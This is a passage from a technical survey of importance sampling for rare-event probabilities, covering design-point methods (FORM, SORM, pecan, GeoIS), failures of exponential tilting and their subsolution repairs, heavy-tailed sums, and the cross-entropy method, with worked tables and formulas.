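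The first fraction is nearly $\Phi(-\beta)$. If $k_i$ approaches $-1/\beta$, the boundary follows the sphere of radius $\beta$, so many points are almost equally close to the origin, and the formula diverges.

Small curvatures add up when there are many inputs. Take $\beta = 5$ and an exactly parabolic boundary with $k_i = 0.1$ in every direction:

| | 10 curved directions | 100 curved directions |
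|---|---|---|
| First-order formula | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Second-order formula | $3.9 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4.7 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| True probability | $3.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-18}$ |

With 100 directions, the first-order formula is wrong by a factor of $10^{11}$. The second-order formula is still about 175 times too high, because $q$ is no longer small and the dropped factor matters. *Asymptotic analysis of rare events in high dimensions* (Katsevich and Katsevich, 2025) shows that, for well-behaved boundaries, this error is small when $d^2/\beta^2$ is small. In the table, that ratio takes the values 4 and 400.

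### Centring a proposal at the design point

Neither formula comes with an error estimate or improves with more model runs. Sampling fixes both problems. According to *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023), Hohenbichler and Rackwitz used importance sampling to improve the first- and second-order estimates. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) describes another version, in which the engineer centres the sampling density on the design point, assuming that a small neighbourhood around it holds most of the failure probability.

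The usual proposal is a normal distribution with mean $u^*$ and unchanged variance. As in one dimension, shifting the mean of a standard normal vector by $u^*$ is an exponential tilt with $\theta = u^*$. The weight is $e^{\beta^2/2 - u^*\cdot u}$, and the guarantees for tilting hold under the same conditions.

In physics the input is usually a whole history of random forcing, and the instanton is the most likely history that produces the event. *Instanton based importance sampling for rare events in stochastic PDEs* (Ebener, Margazoglou and colleagues, 2018) simulates a modified equation for the fluctuations around the instanton, then reweights the results with Girsanov's theorem, which gives the continuous-time version of the weight above. This method recovered the distribution of velocity gradients from its centre to its far tails. A review, *Numerical computation of rare events via large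 deviation theory* (2018), likewise treats the instanton as the optimal tilt for importance sampling. *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (Schorlepp, Tong and colleagues, 2023) computes instantons and second-order corrections for equations with thousands of discretised random inputs.

### Correcting the shift for curvature

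As the previous section described, the shifted proposal wastes most of its samples too far beyond the boundary, and the waste grows as failure becomes rarer. Li and colleagues prove how curvature adds to it. In the notation used here, their result for the one-sample relative variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{p^2} \approx \beta\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\prod_{i=1}^d \frac{1+\beta k_i}{\sqrt{1+2\beta k_i}} .$$

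As the noise variance $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $\beta$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$ and the products $\beta k_i$ stay constant, which is why the relative error grows like $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$. The product over $i$ is never below 1, so any curvature makes the shift less efficient. The theorem requires $1 + 2\beta k_i > 0$ in every direction, whereas the second-order formula needs only $1 + \beta k_i > 0$.

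Their first remedy keeps the proposal and adds a control variate, a second quantity with a known mean that they compute from the same samples. This control variate is nearly the contribution that a sample would make if the boundary were exactly the parabola, and its mean is the second-order formula. If its average over a batch of samples exceeds the known mean, the batch has probably overestimated the failure probability too, and the method subtracts the estimated excess. The remaining error comes mainly from the thin gap between the parabola and the true boundary. The relative error then stays bounded as $\varepsilon$ vanishes.

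This theorem applies to a truncated estimator. To make the mean exact, the control variate includes a factor that gives it infinite variance. The infinite variance comes from samples more than $2\beta$ standard deviations beyond the design point, which occur with probability $8 \times 10^{-24}$ at $\beta = 5$. Li and colleagues therefore analyse a version that discards contributions beyond a closer cutoff, and show that the full and truncated estimators agree on every sample with probability tending to 1.

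The other remedy, "pecan" sampling (piecewise-exponential, curvature-corrected and anisotropic), replaces the normal proposal with one that copies the shape of the zero-variance distribution near the design point. It draws each $v_i$ from a normal distribution with variance $1/(1+\beta k_i)$, then a height above the parabola from an exponential distribution with mean $1/\beta$. With a small probability, proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, it samples below the parabola instead, since part of the failure set may lie there. The relative error then falls as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$.

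The variance theorem again covers only samples within a fixed distance of the design point along the boundary. Without this restriction, the constant in the theorem is infinite when the part below the parabola has an exponential tail. A separate analysis using the Kullback–Leibler divergence does not need the restriction and shows that the critical sample size tends to one.

Li and colleagues first test these methods on the small system mentioned earlier, which consists of two coupled stochastic differential equations,

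$$dx = (-x - xy)\,dt + \sqrt\varepsilon\,dB^x, \qquad dy = (-4y + x^2)\,dt + \tfrac12\sqrt\varepsilon\,dB^y,$$

where $B^x$ and $B^y$ are independent Brownian motions, the continuous-time limit of random walks. Both variables start at zero, and the event is $x + 2y \ge 3$ at time 1. Cutting the time interval into 2,000 steps gives the 4,000 normal inputs. With 100,000 trajectories at each of 16 noise levels, the control variate held the error roughly constant as $\varepsilon$ fell, and pecan sampling reduced it. Pecan sampling with its own control variate had the smallest error, though no theorem covers that combination yet.

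A harder test uses the Korteweg–de Vries equation, a model of shallow-water waves, with random forcing. The event is a wave height of at least 8.39 at a chosen place and time, and there are 2,000 normal inputs. The table converts the median errors that Li and colleagues report into the number of samples needed for a 10% relative error:

| Method | $p \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $p \approx 3.6 \times 10^{-18}$ | $p \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-154}$ |
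|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shift | 4,400 | 6,900 | 20,000 |
| Plain shift with control variate | 2,400 | 2,200 | 1,500 |
| Pecan | 1,400 | 590 | 66 |
| Damped pecan | 770 | 240 | 61 |
| Damped pecan with control variate | 510 | 130 | 44 |

One direction with $\beta k_i \approx 57$ accounts for much of the plain shift's inefficiency, since by the formula above it multiplies the relative variance by 5.4. Pecan sampling corrects for the curvature by shrinking the standard deviation in that direction to 0.13, which suits very rare events. But at $p \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-4}$ the failure set extends well beyond the region where the parabola is accurate, and the few samples that land outside it carry large weights, so the plain shift does better. Li and colleagues responded with the damped version, which weakens the curvature correction at high noise.

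Refining the simulation from 1,000 to 4,000 inputs hardly changed the errors. The savings are largest for probabilities that few safety engineers would need to estimate. At $10^{-7}$, the best version needs about a ninth as many samples as the plain shift, not counting the one-off computation of the instanton and 100 curvature directions.

### GeoIS and its error bound

Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026), in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, arrived independently at almost the same proposal, which they call GeoIS. They draw the $v_i$ as in pecan sampling and an exponential height $Y$ with mean $1/\beta$. With probability $w$ the sample goes to height $Y$ above the parabola, and otherwise to depth $Y$ below it. The density formula used to derive SORM also supplies the weights. Each failing sample contributes

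$$p_{\text{SORM}}\times\begin{cases} e^{-(q(v)+Y)^2/2}\,/\,w & \text{above the parabola,}\\[2pt] e^{2\beta Y}\,e^{-(q(v)-Y)^2/2}\,/\,(1-w) & \text{below it.}\end{cases}$$

The simulation thus estimates the ratio of the true probability to the second-order formula.

The lower branch is usually inefficient because most of its samples do not fail. But without it, the proposal would be zero on any part of the failure set that dips below the parabola, and no number of samples would remove the resulting bias. If the lower branch stayed very close to the parabola, a rare sample from a part of the failure set far below the parabola would have an enormous weight. Wang and colleagues chose the same exponential distribution on both sides because it works for a wide range of depths.

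With $N$ samples, they bound the mean squared relative error, which for an unbiased estimator is the relative variance, by an expression of the form

$$\frac1N\left(\frac1w - 1 + \frac{\epsilon_+}{w} + \frac{\epsilon_-}{1-w}\right) + \text{an exponentially small term.}$$

The part $1/w - 1$ is due to the lower branch and equals 1 when $w = 0.5$ and 1/9 when $w = 0.9$. The corrections $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ depend on the boundary's second, third and fourth derivatives at or near the design point, and their leading term is typically proportional to $d/\beta$. As in the pecan theorem, the bound holds for a localised estimator, which agrees with the real one with high probability. Unlike earlier results, the bound makes the dependence on dimension explicit and does not require failure to be so rare that SORM is already accurate.

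Wang and colleagues describe the growth with dimension as a mild polynomial, but for a failure set of fixed shape it is polynomial only while $d^2/\beta^2$ stays bounded, because the corrections also contain a factor exponential in that ratio. If the ratio grows without bound, the guarantee can require exponentially many samples.

The method's relative variance can be far below its bound. On the parabola with 100 curved directions, where the lower branch is unnecessary, the bound is about $3 \times 10^{14}$, but the actual value is about 3. So 300 samples give a 10% error, even though SORM alone is wrong by a factor of 175. The plain shift would need about 330 million samples, because its samples spread so far along the curved boundary that only one in 80,000 fails.

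In their own experiments, GeoIS with $w = 0.9$ reduced the relative variance about 20-fold compared with the plain shift when failure meant leaving an ellipsoid, and about 40-fold when it meant a large portfolio loss. In their test on a diffusion equation with a random coefficient and 150 inputs, GeoIS had about a tenth of the relative variance of a cross-entropy method that adapts its proposal within a few important directions.

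### What the design point requires

All these methods require the gradient of the failure score, and the curvature corrections also require second derivatives. An engineer can compute these derivatives for a differential equation by differentiating the solver. A program that returns only "pass" or "fail" provides no gradient to guide the search. The boundary must also be smooth near the design point. Li and colleagues' theorem assumes that the score has three continuous derivatives, and Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the boundary has four.

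The hardest requirement is that a single point dominates. When an optimiser stops at $u^*$, we know only that no nearby failing point is closer to the origin. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces* warns that such downhill searches can miss the global optimum when the score has a complicated landscape. Repeating the search from different starting points helps, and in the Korteweg–de Vries test it found other local minima, all farther from the origin than the instanton in use. But no finite number of restarts proves that nothing closer exists. Wang and colleagues need two global conditions, that no failing points lie below the boundary near $u^*$ and that the failure set does not come back towards the origin elsewhere. They can verify both when the score is concave, but few complex simulators have a concave score.

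### Several design points

If a failure set has two important regions, the proposal needs a component for each. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) includes a two-variable example with design points at distances 2.91 and 3.09 from the origin, in widely different directions. Replacing the boundary with the two tangent planes gives a failure probability of $2.82 \times 10^{-3}$. A proposal centred only at the nearer point would normally give $1.83 \times 10^{-3}$, which is 35% too low. About 370 samples, half centred at each point, are enough for a 10% error.

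Bai and colleagues prove that such a mixture is logarithmically efficient if it includes every dominating point. Give the component centred at $a_j$ the share $\alpha_j$, and suppose that each failing $u$ lies beyond the plane through at least one $a_j$, so that $a_j\cdot(u - a_j) \ge 0$. The mixture density is at least $\alpha_j$ times that component's density, and therefore

$$w(u) \le \frac{1}{\alpha_j}\,e^{-|a_j|^2/2 \,-\, a_j\cdot(u-a_j)} \le \frac{1}{\alpha_j}\,e^{-\beta^2/2} .$$

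This is the bound for a single dominating point, multiplied by $1/\alpha_j$. If the mixture omits a dominating point, efficiency can fail without warning. The earlier example with two failure regions shows this, as does *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020).

If the failure set is a known union of convex pieces, the engineer can find one point for each piece. *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic* (2017) does this for traffic models that are mixtures of normal distributions, repeating the search for each component of the mixture.

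*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) shows how to find the points without knowing the pieces, when a neural network or a random forest (an average of many decision trees) determines failure. An optimiser that handles both continuous and whole-number variables finds the failing point nearest the origin. The algorithm then excludes everything beyond the plane through that point and searches again, until no failing points remain. The final search proves that the list is complete, which restarting a gradient search cannot do. But the optimiser needs the predictor's internal equations, so the method does not apply to a simulator that the engineer can only run. Some failure sets also need an impractical number of points. For example, if failure means leaving a sphere centred on the origin, every point on the sphere is a design point.

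The shares $\alpha_j$ also affect how many samples are needed. In a three-dimensional test in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014), the user knows roughly where the rare events are but not how widely to sample around them. The proposal mixes 108 normal components with the nominal distribution, which is included to prevent extreme weights. Optimising the shares reduced the variance about 25-fold compared with equal shares. The optimised mixture drew very few samples from the widest components and gave the largest shares to the least rare regions.

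## Failures of tilting and their repairs (from 1995)

Until the mid-1990s, simulation researchers widely assumed that the tilt suggested by large-deviations theory would make a good proposal in more complicated problems too. Dupuis and Wang (2005), in *Subsolutions of an Isaacs equation and efficient schemes for importance sampling*, call this choice of tilt the "standard heuristic" and say it is efficient only in very special situations. In 1995, Paul Glasserman and Steven Kou showed that the heuristic can fail for two queues in series. Two years later, Glasserman and Yashan Wang gave simpler counterexamples in which the relative error grows without bound as the failure being estimated becomes rarer.

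### Two queues in series

Customers arrive at one station, are served there, and move on to a second. Each event is an arrival with probability $\lambda$, a service at the first station with probability $\mu_1$, or a service at the second with probability $\mu_2$, where $\lambda < \mu_2 \le \mu_1$. The system starts empty and fails if the total number of customers reaches $L$ before it empties again. In 1989, Parekh and Walrand proposed extending the single-queue tilt in the obvious way, by swapping the arrival probability with the smaller service probability, $\mu_2$.

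In a single queue, this swap gives every overflowing run the same weight. With two stations, each arrival multiplies the weight by $\lambda/\mu_2$ and each service event at the second station multiplies it by $\mu_2/\lambda$. If the second station is empty, a service event there removes nobody but still raises the weight. A run that overflows after $K$ such idle events has the weight

$$w = \left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu_2}\right)^{L-K}.$$

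Dupuis, Sezer and Wang (2007) use $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = 0.45$ as a test case in *Dynamic Importance Sampling for Queueing Networks*. With these rates, each idle event multiplies the weight by 4.5. While the second station is empty, the proposal produces an idle event with probability 0.1, which contributes a factor of $0.1 \times 4.5^2 = 2.025$ to the second moment. Runs with $k$ idle events in a row therefore contribute in proportion to $2.025^k$, so the sum over $k$ diverges and the variance is infinite for every $L$ above 1.

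For $L = 20$ the true probability is $6.0 \times 10^{-12}$, about 70 times the weight of a run with no idle events. Runs with three or more idle events must account for most of this probability, but the proposal seldom produces them. Glasserman and Kou found that the swap is logarithmically efficient for some rates but fails when the service rates are nearly equal and arrivals are rare. *On state-independent importance sampling for the GI|GI|1 tandem queue* shows that the swap is the only fixed tilt that can be efficient, even when the times between events have general distributions.

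### A failure set with two sides

The other counterexamples need no queues. The earlier example with two failure regions is of this kind. In its general form, a standard normal variable $N$ causes failure when $N \ge a$ or $N \le -b$, with $b$ slightly larger than $a$, and the standard heuristic samples from a normal distribution centred at $a$. Write $\varphi$ for the standard normal density. The weight is $e^{-ax + a^2/2}$, and completing the square gives the integrand of the second moment:

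$$\frac{f(x)^2}{g(x)} = e^{-ax+a^2/2}\,\varphi(x) = e^{a^2}\varphi(x+a).$$

This is a normal curve centred at $-a$, the mirror image of the proposal's centre, and multiplied by $e^{a^2}$. Integrating it over the two sides of the failure set gives

$$E[Z^2] = \underbrace{e^{a^2}P(N \ge 2a)}_{\text{above } a} \;+\; \underbrace{e^{a^2}P(N \ge b-a)}_{\text{below } -b} .$$

The first term is the harmless one from the one-sided problem. In the second, $P(N \ge b-a)$ is nearly 1/2, so the term grows like $e^{a^2}$ while $p^2$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-a^2}$. The table divides both terms by $p^2$ for $b = 1.01a$:

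| $a$ | $p$ | Plain Monte Carlo | Side above $a$ | Side below $-b$ | Samples per visit below $-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 390 | 1.2 | $6.0 \times 10^{8}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{9}$ |
| 4 | $5.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 17,000 | 1.6 | $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 5 | $5.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2,000,000 | 2.1 | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{23}$ |

As the last column shows, the number of samples needed to see the lower side even once grows roughly like $p^{-4}$, so a typical experiment again gives no warning.

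The problem can arise even when the two sides are not this close. If failure depends on the mean of $m$ standard normals, the lower side contributes about $e^{m(a^2/2 + ab - b^2/2)}$ to the second moment. The variance grows as failure becomes rarer if $b < 2.41a$, and it exceeds that of plain Monte Carlo if $b$ is below about $2.73a$. Logarithmic efficiency requires $b \ge 3a$, by the condition of Dieker and Mandjes.

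Dupuis and Wang also discuss a counterexample with a random walk in the plane that drifts downwards in both coordinates. A run fails if either coordinate ever passes a high level. A tilt aimed at the first coordinate gives a failing run the weight $e^{-\gamma_1 S}$, where $\gamma_1$ is the tilt and $S$ is the final value of that coordinate. If the second coordinate causes the failure, the first may have drifted far below zero by then, so the weight can be enormous.

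### Accuracy at realistic sample sizes

A huge variance does not always mean a bad estimate. Choi and Glynn let the number of samples grow as $e^{rm}$ and work out how fast the relative error shrinks. Suppose failure means that the mean of $m$ standard normals is above 1 or below $-1.2$, and the proposal is tilted to 1. Their formula gives a relative error of about $e^{-m\,\ell(r)}$, with

$$\ell(r) = \min\left\{\frac r2,\;\; 0.22 + \frac12\max(r - 2.42,\,0)\right\}.$$

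The error first falls at the usual square-root rate, as the estimate of the upper side improves. It stalls at $r = 0.44$, where the missing lower side becomes the main error, and falls again only from $r = 2.42$, when samples begin to reach that side. Plain Monte Carlo samples the lower side much sooner and becomes more accurate than the tilted estimator at $r = 0.94$. Since $p$ is roughly $e^{-m/2}$, reaching that point takes about $p^{-1.9}$ samples, which is impractical for most rare events.

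Choi and Glynn conclude that which estimator is better depends on the budget and the required accuracy, and that a simple tilt is often good enough. For $p = 10^{-6}$, the error in this example stops falling at about 0.6%, which most engineers would accept. But with the lower threshold at $-1.01$, it would stop falling at about 44%.

They also show that, on this exponential scale, a mixture is as accurate as its best component at each sample size. A defensive mixture, which keeps a fixed share of the nominal distribution, would therefore match the accuracy of the tilt at smaller sample sizes and that of plain Monte Carlo at larger ones.

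### Tilts that depend on the current state

If the engineer knows both sides, a mixture of two tilts solves the problem, as earlier sections showed. Such a mixture draws one tilt at the start of each run and uses it throughout. But in the two queues, the right tilt changes during the run, depending on whether the second station is empty. With a state-dependent proposal, the distribution of each step depends on the system's current state.

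Dupuis and Wang first test this on the mean of normal variables, where failure is a mean of 0.2 or above or $-0.25$ or below. Before each draw, the algorithm picks the upward or downward tilt at random, with probabilities that depend on the sum so far and the number of draws left. At the start, it picks the upward tilt about 75% of the time. If the sum is 40% of the way to the lower threshold halfway through the draws, it picks the downward tilt about 94% of the time.

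With 500 terms and 20,000 runs, the estimate was $3.92 \times 10^{-6}$ with a standard error of 2%, and the exact value is $3.88 \times 10^{-6}$. This is a weak test of the repair, because the lower side accounts for only 0.3% of the failure probability and a fixed upward tilt would usually have been about as accurate. With 100 terms, where the lower side accounts for 21%, the estimate was within 1% of the exact value.

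### The game and the subsolution condition

The probabilities for picking each tilt come from a game. At every state, one player chooses the proposal to make the second moment small, and a fictitious opponent chooses the system's path to make it large. As failure becomes rarer, the value of this game approaches the solution of a partial differential equation, the Isaacs equation. This equation can be hard to solve, but Dupuis and Wang showed that a *subsolution*, a function satisfying certain inequalities, is enough.

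For the two queues, let $x = (x_1, x_2)$ be the queue lengths divided by $L$, and let $W(x)$ be a smooth function with gradient $s = (s_1, s_2)$. An event with nominal probability $\theta_i$ moves the queue lengths by $v_i$. The proposal multiplies each $\theta_i$ by $e^{-s\cdot v_i/2}$ and renormalises. $W$ is a subsolution if

$$\lambda e^{-s_1/2} + \mu_1 e^{(s_1-s_2)/2} + \mu_2 e^{s_2/2} \le 1 \quad\text{at every state,}$$

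if $W \le 0$ wherever the system has failed, and if $s_1 \ge s_2$ when the first station is empty and $s_2 \ge 0$ when the second is.

A subsolution guarantees a second moment of at most about $e^{-L\,W(0)}$. This follows from how the quantity $w\,e^{-L\,W(x)}$ changes along a run of the nominal system. When both stations are busy, one step multiplies it on average by the square of the left-hand side above, which is at most 1. The conditions at the empty stations ensure that idle events do not raise this average. The quantity starts at $e^{-L\,W(0)}$, so its average at failure, counting runs that don't fail as zero, is at most that. Since $W \le 0$ at failure, the quantity is at least $w$ there, so the same bound holds for the average of $w$, which is the second moment. The argument is exact for a linear $W$ and approximate for a curved one, with an error in the exponent that vanishes relative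 to $L$.

The best possible value of $W(0)$ is $2\gamma$, where $\gamma = \log(\mu_2/\lambda)$, because $p$ decays like $e^{-\gamma L}$ and the second moment cannot be smaller than $p^2$. Parekh and Walrand's swap corresponds to $W(x) = 2\gamma(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. This function reaches $2\gamma$ and satisfies every condition except the one that applies where the second station is empty, because its $s_2$ is $-2\gamma$, which is negative.

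Dupuis and colleagues repair it by taking a smoothed minimum of three linear functions. When the second station has customers, the proposal still uses the original swap. When that station is nearly empty and the two service rates are equal, the proposal swaps the arrival probability with the first station's service probability instead. The second station's service probability keeps its nominal value, so an idle event no longer changes the weight. Near the empty system, the proposal returns to the nominal distribution.

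With this proposal, 20,000 runs gave an estimate of $3.75 \times 10^{-31}$ for the overflow probability at $L = 50$, with a standard error of 4%. The exact value is $3.80 \times 10^{-31}$. More stations make the problem harder. For nine stations and $L = 30$, 100,000 runs gave a standard error of 15%.

They prove that the method is logarithmically efficient if the smoothing becomes finer as $L$ grows, but not too quickly. The special region near the empty second station must widen, measured in customers, as $L$ grows. In their experiments, very fine smoothing made the estimates worse. The efficiency guarantee also concerns only the exponential rate. Spiliopoulos (2017), in *Importance sampling for metastable and multiscale dynamical systems*, warns that asymptotically optimal proposals built from large-deviations paths can perform poorly in practice, particularly when a system stays near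 a stable state for a long time.

To use a subsolution, the engineer must know the probability of every event in every state, including how those probabilities change when a station is empty, and must construct $W$ by hand. *Importance sampling for non-Markovian tandem queues using subsolutions* (Buijsrogge, de Boer and Scheinhardt, 2019) extended the method to general arrival and service times, with a proof that relies on a mild conjecture. For a small enough Markov chain, a computer can find the best state-dependent proposal exactly.

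### Heavy tails

Heavy-tailed variables, such as log-normal and Pareto ones, have no finite moment generating function to tilt with, and a sum of them also fails in a different way. For a sum $S_m$ of $m$ independent positive variables with a common heavy tail $\bar F(u) = P(Y > u)$,

$$P(S_m > u) \approx m\,\bar F(u) \quad\text{for large } u.$$

Asmussen and colleagues describe the conditional distribution behind this formula. Given failure, one variable is larger than $u$ and the other $m-1$ follow their usual distribution. With light tails, by contrast, the distribution of every variable shifts a little.

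Picking one variable at random and forcing it above $u$ gives an estimate that is too low, because this proposal never produces failures caused by two moderately large variables together. Asmussen and colleagues report that the most obvious schemes of this kind do not improve the variance asymptotically.

Instead of tilting, Juneja and Shahabuddin replaced the tail $\bar F$ with $\bar F^{\,\theta}$, where $\theta$ is small. For a Pareto tail $(1+x)^{-\alpha}$, this lowers the exponent from $\alpha$ to $\theta\alpha$. The new exponent should be proportional to $1/\log u$, so that very large values become common. If every variable gets the new tail, the squared relative error grows like $(\log u)^m$, so the estimator is logarithmically efficient but needs many samples when $m$ is large.

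Asmussen and Kroese (2004), in *Improved algorithms for rare event simulation with heavy tails*, use the fact that each variable is equally likely to be the largest, so that

$$P(S_m > u) = m\,P(S_m > u \text{ and } Y_m \text{ is the largest}).$$

Changing the tail of $Y_m$ alone reduces the growth to $\log u$. But they do better without any importance sampling. They draw the first $m-1$ variables from the nominal distribution, with sum $S_{m-1}$ and maximum $M_{m-1}$. The last variable must then exceed both this maximum and the remaining distance to $u$, which has a known probability. Each run therefore contributes

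$$Z = m\,\bar F\big(\max(M_{m-1},\; u - S_{m-1})\big).$$

They prove that this estimator has bounded relative error for Pareto-like tails, which they believe was a first for heavy-tailed variables. They tested it on long waiting times in a queue at 75% load, where the number of terms in the sum is itself random. The table converts one set of their results, for a tail exponent of 0.5, into the number of runs needed for a 10% error:

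| Method | $p \approx 10^{-2}$ | $p \approx 10^{-11}$ |
|---|---|---|
| New tail for every variable | 260,000 | 8,200,000 |
| Juneja and Shahabuddin's refined version | 2,600 | 24,000 |
| New tail for the largest variable only | 1,400 | 6,400 |
| Exact probability for the largest variable | 76 | 76 |

The method needs the formula for $\bar F$ and a failure event simple enough to solve for the last variable. For Weibull tails, $e^{-x^\beta}$, the proof of logarithmic efficiency works only if $\beta$ is below 0.585.

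### Learning an unknown threshold

Lam (2012), in *Efficient Importance Sampling Under Partial Information*, asks how much of a model can be unknown before tilting fails. The rare event is that a function $h$ of a sum of $m$ light-tailed variables exceeds a limit. The engineer knows the distribution of the variables but can only evaluate $h$ through a noisy simulator. The correct tilt shifts the mean of the sum to the value where $h$ reaches the limit. If the engineer sets the mean too low, the estimator's variance can grow exponentially with $m$.

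Lam's procedure first searches for the critical sum with $t$ evaluations of $h$, then makes $n$ runs with the corresponding tilt. The mean squared relative error is of order $\sqrt m/n + m/t$, so neither $t$ nor $n$ needs to be exponentially large. Mixing about $\sqrt m$ tilts that cover all possible critical sums avoids the search but gives an error of order $m/n$. The search is the better choice when evaluating $h$ takes little computation compared with a simulation run.

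Lam calls the assumptions impractical for real applications. In particular, $h$ must be increasing, with known bounds on its slope, so the failure set has only one side.

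## The cross-entropy method (from 1997)

All the methods so far require someone to analyse the failure event before simulating it, by solving for a tilt, locating a design point or constructing a subsolution. In 1997 Reuven Rubinstein proposed fitting the proposal to simulation runs instead. The engineer chooses a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, runs the simulator, and adjusts the parameters until the proposal resembles the runs that came closest to failing. Rubinstein's first version chose the parameters that minimised the estimated variance. In 1999 he replaced the variance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also known as the cross-entropy distance. With this change, each adjustment is often just a weighted average.

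The cross-entropy method only needs the simulator to return a failure score $h(x)$ for each run, where failure means $h(x) \ge z$. It needs no gradients or equations from inside the simulator.

### From a divergence to a weighted average

Let $g(x; v)$ be the proposal with parameters $v$. Its divergence from the zero-variance distribution is

$$D(g^*\|g_v) = E_{g^*}[\log g^*(X)] - E_{g^*}[\log g(X;v)] .$$

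Only the last term depends on $v$, so minimising the divergence means maximising that term. Substituting $g^* = f\,\mathbf 1_A/p$ turns it into an expectation under $f$ divided by $p$. Dividing by a constant doesn't move the maximum, so the unknown $p$ drops out:

$$v^* = \arg\max_v E_f\big[\mathbf 1_A(X)\,\log g(X;v)\big] .$$

Failures are rare under $f$, so the engineer estimates this expectation with samples from another member of the family, $g(x; v')$, and the weights $w_i = f(X_i)/g(X_i;v')$:

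$$\hat v = \arg\max_v \sum_{i:\,h(X_i)\ge z} w_i \log g(X_i;v) .$$

This is maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a distribution to data, applied to the failing runs with each run weighted by $w_i$.

For an exponential family, whose densities are proportional to $k(x)\,e^{\eta\cdot t(x)}$ for fixed functions $k$ and $t$, setting the derivative to zero gives an explicit solution. The fitted proposal must have the same average $t(X)$ as the weighted failing runs. If $v$ is the mean of an exponential distribution, of a normal distribution with fixed variance, or of a variable that is either 0 or 1, then $t(x) = x$ and

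$$\hat v = \frac{\sum_{i:\,h(X_i)\ge z} w_i X_i}{\sum_{i:\,h(X_i)\ge z} w_i} .$$

With unlimited samples, $\hat v$ equals the mean input given failure, $E_f[X \mid X \in A]$. In these three cases the proposals are exponential tilts of $f$, so the cross-entropy method is another way to choose the tilt. For a simple threshold, the tilt from large-deviations theory puts the mean at the edge of the failure set, while the cross-entropy tilt puts it slightly further in, at the average of the failing inputs.

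### The multilevel algorithm

The formula is useless if none of the runs fail. Rubinstein's algorithm therefore starts with a lower threshold that the best runs already reach, fits the proposal to those runs, and raises the threshold from round to round:

```
v ← parameters of the nominal distribution f
repeat
    draw X_1, ..., X_N from g(·; v)
    level ← score that the top share ρ of the runs reach, but at most z
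    w_i ← f(X_i) / g(X_i; v) for each run
    v ← parameters maximising the sum of w_i log g(X_i; ·)
        over the runs with h(X_i) ≥ level
until level = z
draw N_1 new samples from g(·; v) and compute their weights
return (sum of the weights of the failing samples) / N_1
```

The share $\rho$ is typically between 1% and 10%. Each round weights its samples relative to the nominal distribution $f$, so it approximates the best proposal for its own level rather than just copying the previous proposal's best runs. The final estimate uses new samples because the old ones helped choose $v$. Once $v$ is fixed, the estimator is unbiased under the usual support condition.

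Many users also smooth the updates, moving only part of the way to each new fit:

$$v_t = \alpha\,\hat v_t + (1-\alpha)\,v_{t-1} .$$

Smoothing matters most for discrete inputs. If an unlikely component failure happens in none of the top runs, the unsmoothed update sets its probability to zero. The proposal can then never produce it again, and the final estimate omits every system failure that involves it. In *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005) introduce smoothing for optimisation problems, where they found that $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.9 worked best.

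### A five-link network

De Boer and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on a small road-like network with two routes from A to B and a link joining them in the middle. The five travel times are independent and exponentially distributed, and failure means that even the shortest path takes at least 2. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the algorithm needed five rounds:

| | Nominal | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
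|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | – | 0.58 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.92 | 2.00 |
| Mean of link 1 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 1.22 | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Mean of link 2 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.06 | 1.42 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Mean of link 3 (middle) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Mean of link 4 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Mean of link 5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Links 1 and 2 are the only ways out of A, so the network is slow whenever both are slow. The algorithm raised the means of these two links the most, although it was not programmed to favor them. Under the nominal distribution, a batch of 1,000 runs has about a 1.3% chance of containing at least one failure, so a direct fit would almost certainly have had no data.

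The final 100,000 samples gave $p \approx 1.34 \times 10^{-5}$ with a relative error of 3%. Plain Monte Carlo needed $10^8$ samples for the same precision and took about 2,000 times as long.

### Convergence, and how the levels can stall

The levels do not always reach the threshold. *Estimation of Rare Event Probabilities Using Cross-Entropy* (Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein, 2002) shows this with the minimum of several exponential variables. Suppose five repairs take one hour each on average, and failure means that all five take at least three hours, so $p = e^{-15} = 3.1 \times 10^{-7}$. The score is the shortest repair time.

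If the proposal's mean repair time is $v$, the shortest of the five repairs has mean $v/5$ and exceeds $0.46v$ in the top 10% of runs. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the refitted mean is this level plus the original mean of one hour. Repeating the step $v \to 0.46v + 1$ makes the mean converge to 1.85 hours and the level to 0.85 hours. More samples won't help, because this calculation already assumes an unlimited number. With $\rho = 0.02$ the step becomes $v \to 0.78v + 1$, and the level passes the three-hour threshold. For $n$ repairs with original mean $u$, the general condition for reaching a threshold $z$ is $\rho \le e^{-nz/(z+u)}$, where the bound is 0.024 in this example.

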